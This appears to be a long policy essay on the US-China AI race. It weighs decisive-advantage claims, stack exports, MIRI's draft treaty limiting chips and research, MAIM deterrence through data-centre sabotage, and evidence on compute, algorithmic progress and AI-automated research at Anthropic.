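The separation view fails if the first country to build very powerful AI could dominate the others permanently. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, set out a version of this idea in 2024. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* summarises it as a strategy in which a group of allied democracies would advance quickly while denying chips to their rivals. The democracies would then offer authoritarian states a share of AI's economic benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies. States that refused would face a superior, AI-equipped military.

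For a lead to have that effect, the leading system would have to do something important that rivals could not match by other means. Its owner would have to build it into weapons, networks or factories before anyone else caught up. And the advantage would have to survive rivals' responses, including stealing the model or, in China's case, threatening to use nuclear weapons.

The lead has to last longer than it takes to put the technology to use, which is the easiest of these conditions to check. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, observe that American security agencies lack early access to the newest models and buy technology slowly. They conclude that being first "may not prove decisive". If a military needs two years to put a new model fully to use and its rival is a year behind, the rival will have an equivalent model before then. The United States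 was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945, but the Soviet Union still became its equal.

Anthropic's Mythos is the closest we have come to a real test so far. Zhou Hongyi, who heads the Chinese cybersecurity firm 360, described the result as "one-way transparency", in which the United States could see and exploit weaknesses in Chinese systems while China could not see America's. That is a serious military advantage, and it came from improving the model's general ability, since Anthropic had not deliberately trained it on cybersecurity. But in August 2026 Rhodium Group expected China to have an equally capable model within months. A lead that short matters a great deal only if a war happens during it.

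Other critics share Gruetzemacher and Harter's objection that the race has no agreed end. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) describes a contest with "no clear prize or finish line" and adds that victories in the nuclear and space races did not last long or mean much. Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* asks whether progress in AI is a continuum. Even Pham, who wants a national project to reach AGI, concedes that AGI "remains conceptually contested".

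The best reply is that a lead can matter even without a finish line if the leader keeps getting faster. Rhodium Group reports that frontier laboratories already use their models to speed up work on the next ones, and evaluators have begun to measure the effect. Suppose a country makes one unit of progress in its first six months and its pace then doubles every six months, so it makes two units in the next half-year, then four, then eight. A rival that follows the same path six months later never falls further behind in time, but the gap in ability grows from one unit to eight within two years. Eight units is as much progress as the leader would have made in four years at its original pace.

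A gap like that could satisfy the first condition for a decisive advantage. It would not satisfy the second unless AI also sped up building weapons and reorganising armies, because the leader would have only six months to use its lead. The example also assumes that the doubling continues and that the rival copies nothing. If progress slows as the easy improvements run out, or if the rival copies much of each advance through distillation, the gap stays small. These questions are open, so it is unwise to dismiss the decisive-advantage argument as tenuous, as Gruetzemacher and Harter do.

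Rapid self-improvement would also leave less time to check whether each new system was safe. Beall (2025), in testimony to a House committee, accepted both points. He urged the United States to deploy its technology around the world and to beat China commercially and militarily, but said that the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "cannot be won – only survived", and suggested that a treaty might be necessary. If he is right, the possibility of a decisive advantage gives Washington reason to want a binding agreement with Beijing and to stay ahead until it has one.

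### Selling the whole set abroad

The Action Plan predicts that the lead will last because of customers. "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards," it says, and will gain economically and militarily as a result. David Sacks set a threshold for success: "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning."

The White House's executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), from the same month, turns this into a programme. Groups of companies propose packages that must include chips and servers, data systems, models, security measures, and applications for fields such as health care or farming. Each proposal names its target countries and explains who will build, own and operate the data centres. The government can support the chosen packages with loans, guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance.

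Telecommunications is the precedent. Huang recalls that Huawei grew by serving a billion phone users at home and then exported its 5G equipment, which became hard to remove once other services depended on it. Beijing reportedly reserved over 90% of domestic 5G purchases for Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company, and the two have made roughly half of all 5G radio equipment sales outside China and the G7 countries since 2018.

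Models are much easier to replace than radio masts. Many companies already use several at once and send each task to the cheapest one that can do it. The American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending, partly by making cheap Chinese open-weight models the default for its engineers. Rhodium Group concludes that suppliers will find it hard to lock customers in with models, and easier with office software and cloud platforms. A country could therefore win lasting customers with chips, data centres and software while offering models that are competitive but not the best. This supports the separation view, though a supplier whose models fell far behind would find the whole package harder to sell.

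Foreign customers also may not want the whole American package. Chatham House (2026) finds that governments are prioritizing "sovereign AI" and partnerships with domestic technology firms, partly because American companies and the American state have grown so close. A government that wants independence may buy American chips and refuse the rest. Even success abroad might bring less than the Action Plan promises. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) expects that the countries leading in frontier models will not necessarily gain the most economically.

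The export strategy also contains a conflict. The Action Plan calls for selling as widely as possible to allies and for tighter controls on sales to rivals. The advisory firm American Global Strategies (2026) shares the plan's goal of dominance but thinks that controls on general-purpose AI technology may have outlived their usefulness, and that whoever has the largest ecosystem will have a significant presence in China. If so, the United States cannot reach the largest possible market while keeping controls as tight as possible.

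### How Washington came to see a race

The history in Transformer begins in 2017, when China's State Council announced that China meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American firms in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

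Defence suppliers used the same argument to call for larger military budgets. Scale AI, which prepares training data, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, both cited the Chinese threat and won Pentagon contracts, worth $249 million and up to $10 billion respectively. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Schmidt, with many industry figures among its members, recommended a fivefold increase in military spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed sweeping chip controls in October 2022. After ChatGPT appeared the following month, more officials came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever reached it first would keep the advantage.

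The Trump administration still spoke of a race but changed the policy. Some of its advisers did not believe AGI was close, and one, Sriram Krishnan, said the idea had been "effectively proven wrong". That judgement looks hasty now that models help to build their successors, but at the time it shifted the aim from keeping China from reaching AGI first to selling American technology everywhere. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* notes that in May 2025 Sacks cited the need to win to justify exporting advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

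Almost everyone who made the argument stood to gain from it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar build-up of compute and power. He then started a fund, now worth over $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign against a Californian safety bill on the grounds that the bill would help China. Transformer discloses that its own main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also paid for some of the research groups that influenced the Biden administration's thinking.

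None of this makes the argument false, and the interests involved differ. Anthropic has asked for tighter chip controls and Nvidia for looser ones, and both say their policy would help beat China. That is a reason to be wary, because a goal that can be used to justify opposite policies doesn't settle much by itself.

The evidence about China's intentions is mixed. Its main AI programme, which concerns adoption across the economy, does not mention AGI, and its latest five-year plan promises only to "explore" paths towards it. The government has made no concerted move to pool the country's compute, which a national project to build AGI would probably need. Chinese companies are more ambitious. The founder of Zhipu AI told employees in July 2026 that the company was still pursuing AGI, and Rhodium Group thinks Mythos has made the frontier more urgent for Beijing too. American policy may be helping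 to turn China into a rival in the race for AGI. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said the Action Plan's talk of a race for dominance had made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China.

### Whether any country can lead everywhere

In the CSIS interview, Huang compared the United States and China across his five layers. He put the United States generations ahead in chips and about six months ahead in frontier models. He said China has twice as much energy, builds infrastructure much faster, is far ahead in open-source models and has a public more willing to use AI.

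Rhodium Group's index, published in August 2026, divides the technology into eight layers, adding raw materials, communications networks and devices such as phones and robots to the usual list. The analysts convert market shares for individual products into scores from 0 to 4, then average these into scores for broader categories. The semiconductor score, for instance, averages the scores for chipmaking equipment, materials and fabrication. They compare China with the "G7+", which consists of the G7 countries, the rest of the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel.

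| Layer | Rhodium Group's verdict | Part of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | China dominant | China is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic materials |
| Energy | China leads | China has recently added about 100 GW of coal capacity a year |
| Semiconductors | G7+ dominant | TSMC's capacity for chips below 7 nm is over 11 times Huawei and SMIC's capacity at 7 nm |
| Cloud infrastructure | G7+ dominant | The US held about 75% of the world's AI compute in April 2025, and China 15% |
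| AI models | Parity | The US released 45 notable models in 2025, and China 31 |
| Connectivity | G7+ slight edge | Huawei and ZTE have 40% of the market for optical transport equipment |
| Connected devices | China dominant | China made 47% of smartphone exports in 2023 |
| Applications and services | G7+ dominant | 37 US firms earn over $1 billion a year from online business software, and no Chinese firm does |

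Neither side leads everywhere, and the G7+ column makes the United States look stronger than it is, because the score includes its allies. Rhodium Group says American dominance in AI chips depends on foreign manufacturers and on single suppliers of equipment and materials in Asia and Europe. The United States also needs partners to make up for its weaknesses in raw materials, grid equipment and device manufacturing.

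Averaging also hides weaknesses. A country that scores 4, 4 and 1 on three products averages 3, but its weakness in the third product may be enough to stop production. An index meant to test whether a weak layer holds back the others would have to give more weight to the lowest scores. Market share is also a poor guide to what a country could do in an emergency, because it does not show how quickly a buyer could find another supplier.

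Rhodium Group judges that only China has a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency across all eight layers. China has a huge protected home market and the factories to serve it, and it is catching up in chipmaking equipment. Sales in China by the five leading foreign toolmakers fell at an annualised rate of 3% in the seven quarters after mid-2024, while those of the five largest Chinese toolmakers grew at 36%. But foreign firms still hold about three quarters of China's equipment market. Naura, the strongest Chinese toolmaker, does not make lithography machines, and China has not yet shown that it can make high-bandwidth memory at scale. China also needs export markets for what its factories make. Even a self-sufficient country may not lead, because some of what it makes may be worse than what others make.

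It would be slow and expensive for the United States to match this on its own. New rare earth mines outside China take about eight years to open. The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimates that replacing all the Chinese parts in Tesla's Optimus robot would raise its cost from $46,000 to $131,000. In the CSIS researchers' high scenario, data centre investment reaches $2.3 trillion by 2030, not including the cost of rebuilding the industries that supply the data centres.

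Rhodium Group therefore recommends a coalition in which each member specialises and accepts some dependence on the others. It gives the same advice to middle-sized countries, because a complete stack built for one national market would be too small to run efficiently. A coalition could lead in most layers, but the United States would have to share control of that lead. The MATCH Act, which Congress was considering in August 2026, shows how hard sharing control could be. It would use American law to make the Netherlands and Japan stop their companies from servicing restricted chipmaking machines in China. ASML and Tokyo Electron would lose that business, and China could retaliate by withholding the tungsten, molybdenum and magnets that go into their machines.

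## The case for limiting chips and data centres as well

Both the separation view and the every-layer view call for building chips, data centres and power stations as fast as possible. Some researchers think this construction would undo any restraint on algorithms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies the risk of losing control of AI, has the most developed alternative. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty, which would limit both chips and research.

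### What two years of restraint would leave behind

Suppose governments pause frontier training but let companies keep building chips and data centres, which they use to serve customers. When the pause expires or one side breaks it, a developer puts much of this accumulated hardware, called a hardware overhang, into a single training run. The developer skips the models it would otherwise have built along the way, each somewhat larger than the last, and safety researchers lose the chance to study them. The developer doesn't need new methods, because training with more compute, power and data has consistently produced better models, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

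Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. On that trend, the record would double about 3.4 times during a two-year pause, to about 11 times its starting level. A training run that would take 110 days at the largest site at the start of the pause would take about ten days at the largest site at the end.

The figure measures the theoretical top speed of all the AI chips at one site. Epoch AI estimates it mostly from satellite images, permits and power capacity. It doesn't measure the largest training run, because an owner may divide a site among many jobs or link several sites together. The trend is based on only ten observations from five sites. When Epoch AI allowed for errors in its estimates, growth ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, or from five to 26 times over two years.

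Construction plans suggest growth near the lower end of that range. The largest site in late May 2026 had computing capacity equal to about 760,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects the largest site by early 2028 to have the equivalent of 3.7 million, about five times as much. Epoch AI also reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, a rate that amounts to about sixfold growth in two years. A fivefold or sixfold increase is still large enough to worry about.

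Supporters of building more chips and data centres reply that the chips would not sit idle. Demand for the output of AI models seems to be growing much faster than the supply of computing, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Most of the hardware would therefore be serving somebody else, and anyone who wanted it for training would have to cut off paying customers. The lost revenue would make a sudden push to train new models expensive, but it would not stop a government that believed the race had resumed, because most of the chips could be used for either training or serving customers.

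They can also reply that if nobody does the research, no stock of hidden methods builds up. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, two years without a pause would bring a ninefold gain from methods. Hardware would add an elevenfold gain on the single-site trend, making about a hundredfold in total. After a two-year pause in algorithms alone, the developer would have only the elevenfold gain from hardware. The pause would have delayed progress, although the remaining progress would then arrive in one step.

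This reply depends on what the restraint covers. If governments banned only large training runs, researchers could keep running small experiments and save promising methods to use on the new hardware. To prevent that, the restraint has to cover the research itself.

### The draft agreement

Under MIRI's draft agreement, the United States and China would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and a technical body would carry out inspections. Other countries would join later. New training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and those above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring. These limits are low compared with the computation used to train many existing models. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Companies could keep running their existing models.

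The draft by Scher and colleagues would give governments 120 days to bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because a cluster of that size would need two years to reach the banned level of training. On the same assumptions, the site with the most computing power in May 2026 would need about 22 minutes if its owner could use all of it as one machine. Counting the chips at such a site is clearly not enough, and the draft calls for continuous checks on what they are used for.

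Factories could keep making AI chips as long as inspectors could track the chips. But the Executive Council could also cap yearly output, leaving room for replacements and modest growth, so that no country could stockpile enough hardware to race ahead after withdrawing. This optional cap is the draft's most direct answer to the hardware overhang.

The draft agreement's restrictions on research are even harder to reconcile with the separation view. They cover better training methods, the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, and better ways of manufacturing those chips. Nvidia and ASML would have to stop much of their ordinary development work or submit it to monitoring. A country that kept to the agreement could not race in semiconductors, though it could still race to build power stations, which the draft does not restrict.

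Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but include it because limits on hardware would otherwise become less effective over time. If methods kept improving threefold a year, a job that needs 16 H100s today would need about a fifth of one in four years, which an ordinary home computer could supply. Inspectors probably could not monitor everyone's computer, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to try. Progress is also uneven. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of compute by itself, and another such step could come with little warning.

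Scher and colleagues also considered a harsher treaty, under which governments would dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. They decided against this because people would lose the use of today's models, and because letting countries own and make chips gives them a reason to join. So even the people who most want to limit hardware would accept a great deal of it under inspection.

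Supplier countries might find the terms hard to accept. Any transfer of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need the Executive Council's consent, so at first the United States and China would both have to approve each machine that the Dutch company ASML sold to a South Korean factory. The draft allows the Council to admit countries with particular leverage over AI, and the Netherlands would have a strong claim to admission.

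The draft agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for it does not exist. They also think that a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. MIRI therefore proposes starting with much smaller steps, such as a joint promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, followed by advance notice of major training runs. The full agreement is out of reach as a policy for 2026, and is more useful as an estimate of how much governments would have to control to make restraint on algorithms last for decades.

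### Companies that cannot afford to stop

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies, opposes the build-up on political grounds. It argues that when officials treat AI as a contest with China, the leading companies gain public support and protection from regulation, and become too strategically important for the government to let them fail. Opponents of a federal data protection law and of antitrust reforms in 2022 had already cited the race. Since then it has also been used to justify direct investment and subsidies. OpenAI threatened to move its business elsewhere if the American government did not support it enough.

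If this is right, a government that builds hardware first and restrains algorithms later will face stronger opponents. Some hardware programmes are also explicitly intended for frontier training. The European Commission's €20 billion plan for "gigafactories", which AI Now described in 2025, was meant to provide sites with 100,000 processors for training models with hundreds of trillions of parameters.

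Debt could add to the pressure. The combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Companies then have to borrow or draw on savings, and need their data centres to earn money quickly. A better model is one of the surest ways to win customers, so a heavily indebted company would have good reason to fight limits on algorithms.

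But the revenue lenders want doesn't have to come from a stronger model. As long as demand exceeds supply, existing models can keep the data centres busy. The danger would be greater if demand fell, or if a foreign competitor kept improving its models while domestic companies could not.

AI Now's own evidence shows that companies in the industry have different interests. Nvidia and Oracle objected to export controls that closed off foreign markets. Partly to depend less on a few big American customers, Nvidia also promotes "sovereign AI", in which each country builds its own systems. A chipmaker that sells to dozens of governments could survive a pause in frontier AI development more easily than a company that sells access to the best model.

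AI Now shows that companies have used the race to win favours, but it does not show that public money for factories and power lines speeds up progress in algorithms. A government could also make its support conditional on restraint in algorithms. Such conditions may not last, though, since the Biden administration set conditions for its help to the industry and the Trump administration removed them.

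### Data centres as targets

Foreign governments may object to the construction more forcefully. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any major power will sabotage a rival's AI project, or threaten to, rather than let the rival use superintelligence to gain permanent dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The attacks would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres and finally to attacks on targets unconnected with AI. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has said that thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement, for example, should provoke such attacks.

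Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that frontier data centres are vulnerable because their size and heat make them hard to put underground. A country that builds bigger sites therefore alarms a nervous rival more and gives it a larger target. Restraint on algorithms does little to calm that rival, which can see little of it from abroad.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which China buys up advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service. American officials mistake this for a sprint towards superintelligence and begin sabotage, and China may then retaliate. To outside observers, a country that followed the separation view would look much the same as China in this scenario.

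Hendrycks and colleagues urge states to produce AI chips at home, partly to strengthen their bargaining power, and do not conclude that countries should build less. Their scheme can accommodate large data centres as long as rivals can still disable them, and they recommend remote sites so that an attack would kill fewer civilians. Their position is consistent, but a government following it would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and deliberately leave them exposed to attack.

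Critics doubt that the threats would work. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, AI progress comes in small steps, none of which obviously justifies a military response. The attacker would also risk nuclear retaliation. In 2018 the United States declared that it might respond that way to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

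Sabotage may also achieve little. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that developers can restart a spoiled training run from an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise expects deterrence to slow AI without stopping it for good. It warns that if developers secured their projects against cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

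Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their scheme. They also think that even a delay is useful, that deliberately vague warnings have helped protect the American power grid, and that fear of sabotage could push rivals to accept inspections. Their first point is fair, but it also supports limiting chips and data centres, because rivals may attack data centres they fear whether or not anyone has agreed on the rules.

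MIRI would set the trigger earlier, at advanced chip production or large concentrations of compute, because outsiders can monitor those more easily. Racing on hardware would then itself provoke an attack. This trigger would be clearer but much harder to defend politically, since most governments regard data centres as normal businesses and would see a missile strike on one as an outrage. In April 2025 MIRI noted that, apart from export controls, countries did not yet seem to be using threats or sabotage to stop one another's AI. The security argument is therefore about what governments might do if they became much more afraid.

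### What a country gives up when it stops building

Those who favour a hardware race can reply that a country which stops building loses its bargaining power. In April 2025 the United States had about five times as much AI compute as China. If it had stopped building then while China's capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, China would have caught up in about 21 months. China's shortage of advanced chips would probably have slowed this, but Washington would still have had less to offer in negotiations each month.

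This is a good reason not to stop alone. It is a much weaker argument against a cap that binds both countries, which would preserve the ratio between them. Because such a cap would suit the United States so well, China would probably demand something in return, such as a larger share of new chips. The United States could agree to that only if it was willing to let its lead shrink, which is hard to reconcile with the policy of winning in semiconductors "at all costs" that Gruetzemacher and Harter recommend.

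## How progress in chips and progress in algorithms feed each other

Scher and colleagues want to restrict both chips and research, while Gruetzemacher and Harter want to add chips quickly and be cautious only about algorithms. Both plans depend on how much compute researchers need to find better algorithms and how much compute a country needs to benefit from them.

### Why a method can be worth more on a larger model

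If an old method needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain level of performance and a new one needs a quarter of that, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of four. The common estimate that methods improve threefold a year comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who compared hundreds of past language models and estimated a total gain of about 22,000 from 2012 to 2023. Calculating a figure like this requires assuming that a method gives the same gain for models of every size.

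Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replace the single number with a function, f(C). If the old method uses an amount of compute C, the new method reaches the same performance with

C / f(C)

A method is scale-independent if f(C) is the same for every C, and scale-dependent if f(C) changes with C.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that sends each fragment of text through only a few parts of a large model. The gain from this design is 1.1 for a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 for one of 10²⁵ FLOP. The table below adds an intermediate point, assuming that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by the same factor, and a hypothetical method whose gain is always 1.5.

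| Compute with the old method (FLOP) | Gain, scale-dependent method | Compute saved | Gain, scale-independent method | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.1 | 9% | 1.5 | 33% |
| 10²² | 1.8 | 46% | 1.5 | 33% |
| 10²⁵ | 4.0 | 75% | 1.5 | 33% |

A laboratory that could only test at 10²⁰ FLOP would choose the scale-independent method and might abandon the other because its benefit looked too small. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the other method would be much better.

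Gains grow in this way when a new method turns extra compute into better performance faster than the old one does. Researchers measure a model's loss, which is its error in predicting text, and subtract the part that no model can remove. What remains usually falls as a power of compute: a × C^(−α) for the old method and b × C^(−β) for the new one. Setting the two equal and solving for the compute saved gives

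f(C) = k × C^(1 − α/β)

where k is a constant. If α and β are equal, the gain never changes. If β is a quarter larger than α, the exponent is 0.2, so ten times as much compute multiplies the gain by about 1.6, and 100,000 times as much multiplies it by ten.

Measured progress also depends on what researchers compare a new model with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the last. The gain grows by about 63% a year when the models are compared with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one step at a time, but stays at a factor of two when they are compared with an ordinary transformer. The LSTM comparison therefore shows rapid algorithmic progress even though nobody invented anything during the series. A country that kept its methods the same and added more chips could produce the same apparent progress.

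### What it takes to find a method

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop the methods behind two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett identified 36 such methods and added up the compute for all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced each one.

A quarter of the methods needed almost no computing operations. These were mostly faster ways of doing the same calculation, which researchers can check without training a whole model. Some still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a technique for spreading training over many processors, used almost no operations but was tested on hardware about as powerful as 50 H100 chips.

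A cap of eight H100s per developer would have ruled out only about half of the 36 methods. A cap on total operations, set at the amount used to train the 2019 model GPT-2, would also have ruled out only about half. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states. Barnett works at MIRI, which argues for restricting research directly, and the result supports that position.

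However, among methods that needed a significant amount of compute to develop, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. Computing power per dollar grew only 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of developing such a method roughly doubled each year. If the trend lasts until 2028, a typical method will require about 1,000 H100s to develop, and a cap at that level might begin to slow research.

Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, which could account for most of the compute used, since Denain and Wu found that final training runs use only a small part of research compute. Barnett also leaves out later tests on larger models, secret methods at companies such as OpenAI, and everything after a model's initial training on text (pretraining). However, researchers with few chips would probably use less compute by running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones sooner. The study therefore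 shows how much compute researchers used for successful experiments when they had plenty. The minimum they needed could be higher or lower.

### What it takes to benefit from one

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted major methods by whether they help at every scale or mainly on large models, then tested some of them on small language models of two sizes. The methods classed as independent of compute gave a combined gain of up to 3.5. Those classed as dependent on compute made the smaller models worse and roughly matched the baseline on the larger ones. These results fit the classification, but tests at two small sizes can't show how large the benefit of the compute-dependent methods eventually becomes.

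Gundlach and colleagues removed features of modern language models from a small model one at a time and recorded how much more compute it then needed. Most of the features cut compute by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold gain in compute efficiency over the LSTM, but the features together gave only a 7.9-fold gain because some of them overlap.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes and compared how quickly each improved. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. When they extended the trend to the training budgets of 2023, the switch to early transformers multiplied efficiency by 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, multiplied it by another 3.7, and the scale-independent changes by another 2.6. Allowing for rounding,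 the combined gain is about 3,360 times.

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. With a tiny budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the changes together might yield only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold improvement that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to hardware over a decade.

The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and DeepSeek-V3 has more than 20,000 times as many. The trend lines start at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the headline result is for 1.3 × 10²², about a million times as much compute. Over that range, a small error in the slope of an LSTM's curve becomes a large error in the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by varying the difference in slopes by 25% in either direction, and the two algorithmic changes still explained most of the total. Their estimate is also lower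 than Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, which may reflect better data, methods they did not test, or errors in either estimate.

Data could be a large part of the missing factor. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public datasets and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data gave a 12-fold gain and better designs a 3.7-fold gain. However, they trained with at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, and they expect careful data selection to matter less for large models, which can tolerate a lot of poor data. They also argue that new designs mattered mainly because they made it possible to use more compute, by preventing huge training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A study of small models would not show that benefit.

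### How far the studies conflict

Barnett counts methods, while Gundlach and colleagues weigh them by how much compute they save. The transformer shows how both can be right. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the original paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a machine with eight processors. One H100 running at 40% of its top speed could do the same computing in little more than a day. Yet in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the transformer accounts for most of the progress since 2012, and nearly all of its value comes from large training runs. Researchers could therefore have invented the transformer under a cap on chips, but they would not have gotten much out of it.

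The studies disagree about whether researchers with few chips could recognise which inventions matter. Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute would make the best methods hard to identify, since these may look unimpressive on small models. That is plausible, but the transformer is a counterexample. Sanderson and colleagues estimate from the results in its original paper that using it for machine translation was already equivalent to having 20 to 50 times as much compute, so its inventors had good reason to notice its value.

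Researchers in a country under export controls can therefore keep inventing while its economy gets less from their inventions. DeepSeek's founder has described China's position in similar terms. A country that builds chips and restrains algorithms has the opposite problem, because each larger data centre would get more out of existing methods even if its researchers discovered nothing new.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker go further in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), treating algorithmic progress as largely the result of companies' spending on compute. An AI system's "time horizon" is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. The researchers show that if spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, the growth rate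 of time horizons must be proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of time horizons. Using OpenAI's projections of its own compute, they calculated that AI might reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than the trend suggested.

This is the strongest link between hardware and algorithms in any of the studies. But it is partly an assumption, because that study's model excludes the possibility that AI could speed up its own improvement without more chips.

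### When chips supply the researchers

AI systems that do research run on chips, so a country that adds chips can run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. More efficient models also let it run more AI researchers on the chips it already has.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and had Claude rate how automated each kind of work was, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it.

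Claude made these ratings of its own work. They also measure the share of work, which may differ from the share of progress, since a quarter of the work could include few of the most important decisions. But the increase over six months is so large that rating errors are unlikely to explain all of it.

METR looked for the effect on the models themselves in an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic, reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the investigators relied mainly on a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading,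 AI alone would have made the score rise about 1.7 times as fast as before.

METR is also confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, which is hard to reconcile with Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's rule that progress keeps pace with compute. The two may still be compatible, since METR used a different measure of ability, and Anthropic's compute for experiments and for AI research labour may have grown faster than its compute for training. Still, if METR is right, a limit on the growth of training runs would not have stopped a developer from doubling its pace of progress.

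METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research in July. It also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although researchers at Anthropic reported "signs of life". The public cannot check most of this, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, to avoid helping other developers speed up.

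*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer, offers a different explanation for the acceleration. Epoch AI found that the best score on a similar index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers started using reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to make models reason through problems. According to nostalgebraist, that earlier acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's models showed a similar one only in late 2025, so Anthropic may have adopted the same technique later.

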